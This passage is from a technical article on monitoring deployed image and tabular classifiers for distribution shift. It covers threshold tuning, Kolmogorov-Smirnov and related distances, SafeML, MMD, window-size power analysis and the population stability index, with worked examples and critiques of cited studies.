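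This approach has drawbacks. At first the system flags everything, because it has too few labelled outliers to justify accepting anything. When Yamada and colleagues switched the stream to outliers that were harder to recognize, misses rose above 5% until the system had adapted. They also assumed in their tests that the labels were always right and that a fifth of the stream was unfamiliar. Their proof covers a more cautious version of the method than the one they tested. A hospital that already reviews doubtful scans might manage the labelling, but a car can't ask a person to label every sign. *CHILD* (2026) studies the clinical case with a strict limit on how many questions the system can ask physicians in total.

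The newer work therefore supports tuning the threshold on clean data as a starting point, provided the data is held out and plentiful. The larger change is that labels collected during deployment can make up for some of what is unknown about the threat.

### Steps for a known, partly known or unknown threat

In every case, engineers should start with clean data that trained neither the classifier nor the monitor, mark each prediction right or wrong, and keep a separate set for evaluation. They should also decide how many false alarms the system can tolerate.

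**If the threat is known**, developers should add examples of it to the tuning set, from mild to severe. For fog, these should include images the classifier still gets right as well as ones it gets wrong. Developers can then estimate the classifier's error rate in use and the costs of misses and false alarms, and choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. If there are no agreed costs, they can reasonably choose the threshold with the highest g-mean instead, provided the resulting number of false alarms is tolerable at the real error rate.

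**If the threat is partly known**, such as bad weather, the tuning set should contain only threats from that family. Dang and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it, so engineers need to check it themselves. They can tune on fog and snow, test on rain, and then rotate the roles, much as OD-test does with its outlier sets. Computing a separate threshold for each kind of weather also helps. If the thresholds are close, a single compromise threshold will do. If they are far apart, the engineers can use the lowest one that keeps false alarms tolerable, or look for a better score.

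If the threat is unknown, engineers should tune the threshold on clean data alone. With a few hundred errors in the tuning set, they can maximize g-mean and check the false-alarm rate. With fewer errors, or if false alarms must stay rare, it is safer to choose a false-alarm rate and use the scores of correct predictions to set the threshold that gives it. Conformal thresholds can make that rate more dependable. Engineers should then test the fixed threshold on several threats not used in tuning and report both the worst and the average result. Once the monitor is in use, people should label all or some of the alarms and a random sample of accepted inputs. When those labels include enough examples of a new threat, engineers can retune the threshold as they would for a known threat.

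## Comparing a window of inputs with the training data

Even a well-chosen threshold on single inputs will often miss a slight but lasting change, such as the film of dirt on a lens. Suppose the dirt raises a monitor's scores by half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold allows 5% false alarms, a single dirty image exceeds it 13% of the time, which is hard to tell from 5%. The average of 100 scores varies a tenth as much as one score. A threshold on that average, also with 5% false alarms, therefore detects the dirt more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 47% for an average of 10 scores. These figures assume independent inputs, but 100 video frames of the same sign are far from independent.

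Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, measured how window size affects the detection of shifts in real image data. They altered sets of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs by adding noise, rotating images, applying attacks and removing classes, then ran a statistical test on the classifier's softmax outputs at a 5% false-alarm level. The table gives the share of shifts that the test detected.

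| Inputs in the window | 10% of inputs altered | 50% altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 14% | 26% |
| 100 | 25% | 53% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 72% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 85% | 86% |

Even 10,000 inputs didn't reveal everything, partly because some of the added noise was very faint.

Inputs can change without changing their average. Fog, for example, lightens dark pixels and darkens bright ones, which can leave the average brightness unchanged. Most window monitors therefore compare whole distributions.

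### Four distances between two samples

The empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF) of a sample gives, for any value $z$, the share of the sample at or below $z$:

$$F(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[x_i \le z]$$

Its graph is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1. Let $F$ be the ECDF of the reference set, $G$ that of the window, and $H$ that of the two samples combined. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises, Anderson-Darling and Wasserstein distances are then

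$$D_{\text{KS}} = \max_z |F(z)-G(z)| \qquad D_{\text{CvM}} = \int (F-G)^2\,dH$$

$$D_{\text{AD}} = \int \frac{(F-G)^2}{H(1-H)}\,dH \qquad D_{\text{W}} = \int |F(z)-G(z)|\,dz$$

An integral over $dH$ is an average over all the values in both samples. Statistical software often multiplies the Cramér-von Mises and Anderson-Darling distances by a factor that depends on the sample sizes.

Take a reference set of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a window of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7.

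| $z$ | $F(z)$ | $G(z)$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The widest gap is 0.4, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.4. Each gap extends over one unit of $z$, so the area between the staircases is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2. This area is the Wasserstein distance, and it equals the amount by which every value moved up. The Cramér-von Mises distance is 0.12, and the Anderson-Darling distance is 0.66.

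Kolmogorov-Smirnov is most sensitive when a large share of the values crosses one point, usually near the middle of the distribution. Cramér-von Mises adds up the squared gaps along the whole range, so it suits moderate, widespread changes. Anderson-Darling divides the squared gaps by $H(1-H)$, which is small at both ends, so it gives more weight to changes among the rare extreme values. In the example, it multiplies the squared gap at 1 by about 11 and the one at 3 by about 4.

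The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values moved. If a broken sensor turns the 7 into 700, the distance rises from 2 to 140.6. The other three don't change, because they depend only on the order of the values.

A distance of 0.4 is no evidence of a shift here. There are 252 ways to divide those ten values into two groups of five, and 220 of them give a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of at least 0.4. The p-value, the probability that chance alone produces a distance at least this large, is therefore 0.87. With 100 values in each group, chance would produce such a distance less than once in a million times.

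Where no ready formula for the p-value exists, engineers can estimate it by bootstrapping. They draw $B$ random samples from the trusted data and count how many lie at least as far from the reference set as the window does. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, write this for the Wasserstein distance as

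$$p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\big[D_{\text{W}}(X_b^*, X_{\text{train}}) \ge D_{\text{W}}(\hat{X}, X_{\text{train}})\big]$$

where $\hat{X}$ is the window and $X_b^*$ a resample. If 12 of 1,000 resamples reach the window's distance, $p$ is 0.012. The resamples should be the same size as the window, since small samples stray further from the reference by chance.

### How SafeML works

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) uses these distances to build a monitor that needs no access to the classifier's internals and no labels during use.

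1. Train the classifier on trusted, labelled data, and store an ECDF for each feature in each class.
2. In use, collect inputs until the window is full.
3. Let the classifier label the inputs, and group them by predicted label.
4. Compute each group's ECDFs and their distances from the stored ones for that class.
5. Compare the distances with thresholds set in advance. If they are small, trust the classifier. If they are slightly too large, ask for more data. If they are far too large, call a person.

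An ungrouped comparison could raise an alarm over a harmless change in the mix of classes, such as when a car leaves town for the motorway and sees fewer speed-limit signs for 50 and more for 120. Grouping the inputs by class avoids this problem but leaves fewer inputs in each comparison. A window of 200 signs spread over 43 classes has fewer than five per class on average, and the worked example shows that five values provide little evidence.

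The 2020 paper starts from the Chernoff bound, which limits the error in telling two overlapping classes apart. It applies this bound to the difference between training data and new data, but that difference doesn't determine the classifier's error. For example, a classifier might assign values up to 100 to class 1 and higher values to class 2. If the class 2 values move from around 120 to around 180, the distance from the training data is large, but the classifier makes fewer mistakes. Experiments are therefore needed to establish how distance relates to accuracy.

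### Evidence from synthetic data and network attacks

The first experiments used three synthetic datasets with two features and two classes. The researchers converted each distance into an estimated accuracy and compared it with the lowest true accuracy over ten rounds of testing. In one dataset, XOR, the class depends on the combination of the two features. A linear classifier can't learn this rule, and the monitor badly overestimated the classifier's accuracy.

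| Classifier on XOR | Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate | Wasserstein estimate | Anderson-Darling estimate | Lowest true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Decision tree | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wasserstein distances correctly ranked the useless classifier last, but an estimate of 77% for a classifier that is right half the time is a dangerous error. For the same linear method, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate was off by 10 points on the Spiral dataset and 33 on Circle. These tests compared good and bad classifiers on the same kind of data, and none of them included a shift in the inputs.

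The intrusion-detection tests used CICIDS2017, a week of simulated network traffic. Wednesday's traffic includes denial-of-service attacks, and Thursday's includes attacks on web applications. In each of 100 runs, the researchers randomly chose 70% of a day's records for building and testing the classifier and estimated its accuracy on the rest. The Wasserstein distance did well on both days, as did the Kuiper distance, a variant of Kolmogorov-Smirnov that adds together the largest gaps in the two directions. Thursday's estimates varied a lot from run to run. A random split puts the same attacks in both parts, so these results are again weak evidence of how the distances would perform on a new attack.

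In a smaller demonstration that was closer to real monitoring, the researchers took records of one traffic class as the reference and compared them with a moving window of Wednesday's traffic. The distance usually changed when the class did, but it barely changed for one of the six classes, and another had too few records to measure. They called the findings preliminary and judged Kolmogorov-Smirnov the most effective measure overall.

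### Traffic signs and p-values

Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues adapted SafeML to images in their 2021 paper *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*. Their network recognized German traffic signs with 97.97% accuracy. They shrank each image to 30 by 30 pixels and treated every pixel in each of the three colour channels as a feature, which makes 2,700 comparisons per class. They ran 1,000 bootstrap iterations for each comparison and kept only the distances with p-values below 0.05.

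The most detailed analysis covered the 60 km/h sign. The network misread 15 of the sign's 450 test images, and the window size was also 15. Without p-values, the monitor marked differences in the background of the images, but with them, the marked differences were concentrated on the sign. The Wasserstein distance also followed changes in accuracy only when p-values were used. However, about 135 of the 2,700 comparisons would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance even if nothing had changed.

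The Wasserstein estimate was closest to the true accuracy for three of the five safety-critical classes. The Anderson-Darling estimate was closest for one, and a plain statistical lower bound on accuracy was closest for the other.

The test design made detection easier than it would be on a road. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) describes comparing the set of misclassified images with random training images. A real window mixes correct and incorrect predictions that have not been separated. The monitor also has only the predicted labels, so it would have put the 15 misread signs in other classes' groups.

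### From pixels to last-layer features

Raw pixels are poor features for this comparison. If a sign is three pixels further left than usual, hundreds of pixel distributions change although the sign is the same. Farhad and colleagues instead computed the distances from features in the network's last layer. Their network was 99.73% accurate and made too few errors to test the monitor, so they left out one class of sign and treated it as unknown. This lowered accuracy to 97.5%. With enough images, a suitable threshold then completely separated correct from incorrect predictions. They also proposed a power analysis for choosing the window size.

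Most of the errors in that test came from the omitted class, so it mainly shows that the features can reveal one unknown sign. But the broader comparison by Rabanser and colleagues also favors testing values from the network over raw pixels. With 1,000 inputs, separate tests on raw pixels detected 54% of shifts, and tests on softmax outputs detected 70%. A monitor that uses the network's features no longer treats the classifier as a black box, and it can't detect a difference that the network's activations don't contain.

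Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with an uncertainty between 0 and 1, so that a car could be stricter near a school. They made batches of corrupted traffic signs that covered every level of accuracy and fitted a curve from distance to error rate. Distances beyond the largest one in the calibration data count as complete uncertainty. They also added the Epps-Singleton test, which compares the samples' characteristic functions (a Fourier transform of each distribution) and gives p-values without bootstrapping. For that test, the better of two curves had a typical error of 0.33. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of about 0.29 if the accuracies are evenly spread, so either the curve is worse than a constant guess or the 0.33 is on a different scale. The reported R² of 0.81 suggests the scale is different.

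Arshadizadeh and colleagues fed SafeML's alarm into a Bayesian network (a model that combines evidence into probabilities) for a line of automated vehicles. With the speed and distance readings unchanged, an alarm raised the probability of the most critical state from 4% to 54%. In the ten cases they list, SafeML flagged all six signs the classifier misread, but also two of the four it read correctly. They compared the pixel values of one image with those of all training images in the predicted class. A single image nearly always has a narrower range of brightness than a thousand images together, so false alarms are to be expected.

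*Q-SafeML* (Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos, 2025) is the most distant extension, for classifiers that run on quantum computers. It measures the distance between right and wrong predictions, so it needs labels. Across four datasets, the best measure had a correlation of 0.54 with accuracy, which wasn't statistically significant.

### When the distance misleads

SafeML groups inputs by their predicted labels, so it can miss a change that makes those labels wrong. In the earlier example of a classifier that splits values at 100, if the class 2 values drop from around 120 to around 90, the classifier wrongly puts all of them in class 1. If 90 is an ordinary value for class 1, that group still looks fairly normal, and the class 2 group is empty, so there is nothing to compare. Engineers can guard against this by also testing whether the mix of predicted labels has changed, and by running one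 comparison without groups. Both checks will sometimes react to a harmless change in traffic.

The correlation between distance and accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist tested 23 classes of object cut from street scenes and found that distance and accuracy were related, though they show this only in plots and give no coefficients. Road barriers had the lowest accuracy, 76%, and stood out for their large distance. But barriers come in many shapes, which makes them hard to classify under any conditions. A relation across classes doesn't show that the distance will rise when one class becomes harder to classify.

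Rabanser and colleagues found clear cases where the data shifted but the classifier's accuracy didn't suffer. In one, they trained a network on objects photographed from one side and gave it the same objects photographed from the other, and the test detected the change. They also found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes slant differently (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), and this shift was harmless too. A distance that follows accuracy under fog and blur may therefore not follow it under a new camera angle, which has to be tested separately.

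According to SafeML's *Frequently asked questions*, a small distance indicates similarity only under one measure and for one window, and does not by itself establish correctness, robustness or safety. The developers describe the software on its home page as an experimental research implementation, not a safety certification. They leave the choice of window size and thresholds to engineers, who have to validate them for each application.

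### Comparing all the features at once

All four distances look at one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features are related. Suppose half the patients in a children's hospital are young and light and half are older and heavy, each one standard deviation from the average age and weight. A software fault then swaps the two groups' weights, so every patient in the window is either young and heavy or older and light. Both columns contain the same values as before, so every ECDF distance is 0. Grouping the inputs by prediction might reveal the change. If the classifier chooses the dose by weight alone, its large-dose group is now full of young children, and the distance for age rises sharply. Grouping would not reveal a similar change between two features that hardly affect the prediction.

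Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole rows. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, such as

$$k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\sigma}$$

With reference inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and window inputs $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the usual estimate is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

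This is the average similarity within each sample minus twice the average similarity between them. In a large hospital sample with $\sigma = 4$, the average is 0.57 within each sample and 0.37 between them, so MMD² is about 0.40 where the other distances were 0. In the formal definition, which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) credits to Gretton and colleagues, MMD is the largest difference in average that any function $f$ from a limited, smooth family can produce between the distributions $P$ and $Q$:

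$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{\lVert f\rVert \le 1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[f(y)]\big)$$

To get a p-value, the monitor repeatedly shuffles the two samples together, splits them at random and recomputes the distance.

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on 20 artificial data streams from five families. The rule linking the inputs to the class changed, but the distribution of the inputs stayed the same. Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the features and the class missed every shift in two of the families, while MMD detected every shift in all five. However, the data included the true labels, and no monitor can detect this kind of change without them.

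They then artificially changed labels in a table of 137.5 million rows from the online shop Trendyol. When the changes were strong, a faster, approximate form of MMD detected 80% of the affected stretches with 3% false alarms. It was unreliable when they altered fewer than about 0.6% of the labels. Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests raised an alarm everywhere, because some columns worked like ID numbers and the reference set was the first rows of a table. Ordinary MMD on a subsample did almost as badly, with 98% false alarms. Engineers should therefore remove such columns and draw the reference set at random before judging any distance measure.

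A second joint method trains a new classifier to tell the window from the reference set. Following *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), engineers mark reference inputs 0 and window inputs 1, shuffle them, train a classifier $f$ on one part and measure its accuracy on the $n_{\text{te}}$ inputs in the other:

$$\hat{t} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{te}}}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathbf{1}(f(z_i)>\tfrac12) = l_i\big]$$

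Here $l_i$ is the mark on input $z_i$. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be near 50%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives its variance in that case as $1/(4n_{\text{te}})$. An alarm at the 5% level therefore requires an accuracy of about 56% with 200 test inputs and about 68% with 20. The method also uses up part of the window for training. The two joint methods are closely related, since *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) proves that this accuracy test is equivalent to an MMD test with a particular kernel.

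More elaborate tests don't always perform better. Rabanser and colleagues ran a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each softmax output and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. They compared this method with MMD on the codes of an untrained autoencoder, which was the best version of MMD in their experiments, and with a classifier trained to distinguish the window from the training data.

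| Inputs in the window | Separate tests on softmax outputs | MMD on autoencoder codes | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |

For image classifiers, separate tests on the softmax outputs are therefore a reasonable first choice. MMD is better suited to tables with strongly related columns.

The trained classifier can also pick out the inputs that look least like the reference set. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having a person label those inputs and checking how many the original classifier gets right. In their experiments, labeling just 0.1% to 1% of the inputs this way gave a good idea of whether a shift was harmful.

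## Choosing the window size and the distance threshold

A window monitor needs a window size, which is the number of inputs it collects, and a distance threshold, above which it raises an alarm. In a small window, the distance varies so much by chance that a real shift can go unnoticed. A large window takes longer to fill, so a car may drive through fog for some time before the alarm comes. A large window also lets the monitor detect differences that don't matter. With 10,000 independent inputs, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a change in average brightness of 0.028 standard deviations, which is unlikely to affect any classifier.

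The window size and the distance threshold depend on each other. Random variation tends to put small windows further from the reference set than large ones, so a threshold that suits a window of 100 inputs is too high for one of 10,000.

SafeML leaves the window size to an expert and gives no method for calculating it. In 2025, Dunn and colleagues still described tuning the distance threshold as a challenge.

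### Power analysis

Power analysis calculates how many inputs a test needs to detect a shift of a given size. A test's power is the probability that it detects a shift that is really there, so a test with 80% power misses one shift in five. For a change in an average, the usual measure of size is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{|\mu_1-\mu_0|}{\sigma}$$

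If the test compares two groups of equal size, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2} = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. A monitor's reference set is usually far larger than its window, so the reference average has almost no random error and the window needs only half as many inputs.

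| Shift $d$ | Inputs in each of two equal groups | Inputs in the window, very large reference set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 197 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 13 |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of inputs needed to detect it. The same happens if only half of the inputs in the window have shifted, since the average then moves half as far.

The formula applies to averages, whereas SafeML's distances compare whole distributions. If fog changes the distribution but not the average brightness, $d$ is 0 and the formula gives an infinite window, even though a moderate one could reveal the change. When the average moves, the distances tend to need more inputs than the formula gives. For a bell curve that shifts by half a standard deviation, a test on the average needs 32 inputs, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs more than 32 but no more than 80.

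Power analysis also can't determine which $d$ to use. Engineers have to find out how large a shift can get before the classifier's accuracy drops.

### Detection at different window sizes

Experiments show how much the answer depends on the shift. In the study of image shifts described earlier, Rabanser and colleagues also grouped the shifts by strength. These are the shares that separate tests on the softmax outputs detected:

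| Inputs in the window | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 14% | 32% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

The number of inputs needed also depended on the kind of shift. When images of one class were removed, the tests detected the change 7% of the time with 200 inputs, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. When only that class was kept and some of its images were altered, 20 inputs were always enough. Each figure comes from only five random splits of the data, so differences of a few points mean little.

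Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, used much smaller windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs. Their smallest network was 98% accurate on familiar photographs and 84% accurate on a second collection. Detection generally improved with window size, but one library's Cramér-von Mises test did well with only 16 images, while another library's Hellinger distance, which compares two histograms, detected little in small windows. However, the detection rates cover only windows from the second collection. A monitor that always raised an alarm would score 100%, so the comparison can't show how many false alarms the methods raised.

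Their timings also exclude the wait for the window to fill, which is often most of the delay. A drone that takes one picture per second needs 64 seconds to fill the largest window. By comparison, Greco et al. (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real Time*, report that their detector computes its answer in at most 0.2 seconds.

The best size also depends on how quickly the change happens. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that small windows did better for abrupt changes and large ones for gradual changes, and used 60 inputs as a compromise. Part of the reason is that a window can include inputs from both before and after the change, so that it follows a mixture of the old and new distributions (*Deciding When to Decide*, 2026). If 30 of 120 inputs arrived after the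 change, the underlying Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is only a quarter of its full value. A short window soon contains only new inputs. When the change is gradual, each input provides little evidence, and a long window can combine the evidence from more of them.

A useful test reports both delay and false alarms for each window size. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) reports both over 50 trials, for combinations of window size and number of inputs per update.

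### A window of 120 frames

The 2022 study by Farhad and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to choose both the window size and the distance threshold for SafeML. They worked mainly in CARLA, a driving simulator, with three automatic drivers. The safe driver stayed 30% below the speed limit and obeyed every sign. The moderate driver drove at the limit and ignored half the signs, and the dangerous driver drove 30% above the limit and ignored all of them. They trained several classifiers on the driving data and monitored a nearest-neighbour classifier.

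Their procedure had three steps:

1. Calculate Cohen's $d$ between the training and test sets, and use power analysis to find the window size. The largest answer for any driver was 91. A safety factor of 1.3 raised it to 118, and they used 120, the number of frames the simulator produced in four seconds.
2. Measure the distance between the misclassified test data and a sample of the training data, and use it as the starting threshold.
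3. Raise the threshold in steps of 0.1 standard deviations of that distance. At each step, count the alarms in windows where the classifier did badly and in windows where it did well.

| Distance measure | Starting threshold | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.087 | 0.02 |
| Anderson-Darling | 9.64 | 3.61 |
| Cramér-von Mises | 387.83 | 171.57 |
| Wasserstein | 0.000138 | 0.0000622 |

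For the moderate driver, they found a suitable increase for every distance except Kolmogorov-Smirnov. For the dangerous driver, the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse. The results were similar in two other simulated towns.

The procedure is better than guessing, but its first step uses the wrong effect size. If the power analysis used the common settings of 80% power and 5% false alarms, 91 inputs correspond to a $d$ of about 0.42. This $d$ measures the difference between a training set and a test set, and does not show how large a shift would harm the classifier. Using it can also give absurd results, because the window grows as the test set becomes more similar to the training set.

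The evaluation was also easier than real use. A window counted as bad only if the classifier got all 120 frames wrong, and as good if it got 96 right, an accuracy of 0.8. The results exclude windows in between. Misclassifying 60 of 120 frames would be a serious failure, and harder to detect than misclassifying all of them. If misclassified frames lie at a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.4 from the reference set and the other frames follow the reference distribution, a window that is half errors has an underlying distance of only 0.2.

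The earlier traffic-sign test with one class left out has the same weakness, because it compared groups of wrong predictions with groups of right ones. At the network's accuracy of 97.5%, an ordinary window of 120 signs contains about three errors, and the monitor can't separate them from the correct predictions.

Some of the thresholds also have to be measured again when the window size changes. The Cramér-von Mises distance, as defined earlier, never exceeds one third, so a value of 388 must include a factor for the number of inputs. A distance multiplied in this way grows with the window even if the shift stays the same.

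### How often a harmless window exceeds the threshold

Farhad and colleagues count alarms in windows with an accuracy of 0.8, but they don't calculate how often pure chance would carry an unshifted window past the starting threshold. For Kolmogorov-Smirnov, a textbook formula gives an estimate. If the frames are independent, the reference set is very large, and the monitor checks one continuous feature, the probability that an unshifted window of $n$ inputs exceeds the threshold $\tau$ is about

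$$P(D_{\text{KS}} > \tau) \approx 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(-1)^{k-1}e^{-2k^2n\tau^2}$$

With $n = 120$ and $\tau = 0.087$, $n\tau^2$ is 0.908. The first term is $2e^{-1.82}$, or 0.325, and the second term subtracts 0.001, so about 32% of harmless windows would trigger an alarm. Harmless windows of this size have an average distance of 0.079 by chance alone, only slightly below the starting threshold.

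Real video frames are not independent. If neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.6, and the correlation decays steadily over time, 120 frames carry about as much information as

$$120\times\frac{1-0.6}{1+0.6} = 30$$

independent ones. The last column of the table uses this as a rough correction.

| Threshold | Harmless windows flagged, independent frames | Harmless windows flagged, correlation 0.6 |
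|---|---|---|
| 0.087, the starting value | 32% | 98% |
| 0.107, one standard deviation higher | 13% | 88% |
| 0.127, two higher | 4% | 72% |
| 0.147, three higher | 1% | 54% |

An hour of driving contains 900 four-second windows. Even if frames were independent, the starting threshold would cause about 290 false alarms per hour, and a threshold of 0.127 would cause about 37. This high chance variation may be why Farhad and colleagues found no suitable increase for this distance.

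If the monitor raises an alarm when the distance for any one of ten independent features exceeds 0.127, it flags about 35% of harmless windows, compared with 4% for a single feature. Averaging the ten distances first lowers the false alarm rate because chance variation partly cancels out.

### Thresholds from clean windows

It is safer to measure the false-alarm rate directly than to start from misclassified data. Engineers can do this with clean data that they have kept out of training:

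1. Split the held-out clean data into one part for the threshold and another for the final check.
2. For each window size under consideration, draw about 1,000 windows from the first part and compute their distances from the reference set.
3. Put the threshold at a high quantile of those distances. The 99% quantile lets 1% of clean windows trigger an alarm.
4. Add shifts of graded size, such as fog at several strengths. At each strength, measure both the classifier's accuracy and the share of windows the monitor misses.
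5. Choose the smallest window that reliably catches the weakest harmful shift, then check its false-alarm rate on the second part of the clean data.

Step 2 collects the monitor's final value, after it has combined all features and classes. If the monitor uses the largest of 2,700 pixel distances, the quantile of that maximum already accounts for 2,700 chances of a false alarm, so the threshold needs no further correction. A SafeML monitor that compares each class separately needs thresholds that match the number of inputs in each group.

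As a simple example of such a test, suppose a monitor receives one independent reading every ten seconds and its scores follow a bell curve. Its distance is the gap between the window's average score and the reference average, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is the 99% quantile for each window size. The last four columns give the share of windows missed when every reading has shifted by the stated number of standard deviations.

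| Inputs | Time to fill | Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Missed, shift 0.1 | Missed, shift 0.2 | Missed, shift 0.5 | Missed, shift 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 minutes | 0.47 | 8 hours | 98% | 93% | 44% | 4% |
| 120 | 20 minutes | 0.24 | 33 hours | 93% | 65% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 480 | 80 minutes | 0.12 | 133 hours | 65% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,920 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 0.06 | 533 hours | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

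If a shift of 0.2 is harmless and one of 0.5 makes the classifier unreliable, a window of 120 inputs is a good choice. A window of 480 takes four times as long to fill and flags 96% of the harmless shifts. If 20 minutes is too long to wait, a window of 30 may be enough, because a lasting shift gives the monitor several chances to detect it. At that size, the monitor misses a shift of 0.5 in any one window 44% of the time, but misses it in all of three consecutive windows only 8% of the time. Detection can take longer than filling a window, since the shift may begin partway through one.

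A large window flags harmless shifts only because a threshold at the 99% quantile raises an alarm for any detectable change. Engineers can instead put the threshold between the distances for harmless and harmful shifts, here 0.2 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.35, a window of 120 flags 5% of the harmless shifts and misses 5% of the harmful ones. A window of 480 makes each mistake about once in 2,000 windows, and its only remaining drawback is the delay. To choose the threshold this way, engineers need to know how distance relates to accuracy for the kind of shift they expect.

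Clean windows, like bootstrap resamples, must be the same size as the windows in use. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which proposes a monitor for the written reasoning of AI agents, warns against comparing two halves of the clean data instead. The variance of the distance scales with $1/N_{\text{reference}} + 1/N_{\text{window}}$. This sum is 0.0093 for a reference set of 1,000 inputs and a window of 120, but only 0.004 for two halves of 500. For a difference between averages, a threshold set from the halves to give 5% false alarms would therefore produce about 20% in use.

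For video, the clean windows should be unbroken stretches of recordings. Shuffling the frames first would remove the correlation between neighbouring frames and make the threshold far too low. The stretches should also come from many drives, because 1,000 windows cut from three drives mostly represent those three drives. Rabanser and colleagues left correlation between successive inputs as an open problem, so their detection rates don't apply directly to video.

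Even with 1,000 independent windows, only about ten lie above the 99% quantile, so the real false-alarm rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%.

### The population stability index

Banks have monitored the inputs of credit models for decades with fixed thresholds on the population stability index (PSI). To compute it, they divide a column into $B$ bins. With $p_j$ as the share of the reference set in bin $j$ and $\hat{p}_j$ as the share of the window,

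$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{B}(\hat{p}_j-p_j)\,(\ln\hat{p}_j-\ln p_j)$$

If two bins each held half of the customers and now hold 60% and 40%, the PSI is 0.04. If they now hold 75% and 25%, it is 0.27.

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for a closer look, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues trace these cut-offs in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) to an example in a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis, who did not tie them to a sample size or a defined amount of change. Yurdakul notes in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018) that people use them without reference to the rates of false alarms and misses.

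When the population has not changed and the reference shares are fixed, $n \times \text{PSI}$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom, so the average PSI is about $(B-1)/n$. With ten bins, this average is 0.18 for 50 inputs and 0.018 for 500. A cut-off of 0.10 is therefore below the average for 50 inputs and more than five times the average for 500.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several settings and counted how often the PSI reached 0.25. The shifted population had a true PSI of 0.1.

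| Inputs | No shift, 5 bins | No shift, 10 bins | Moderate shift, 5 bins | Moderate shift, 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
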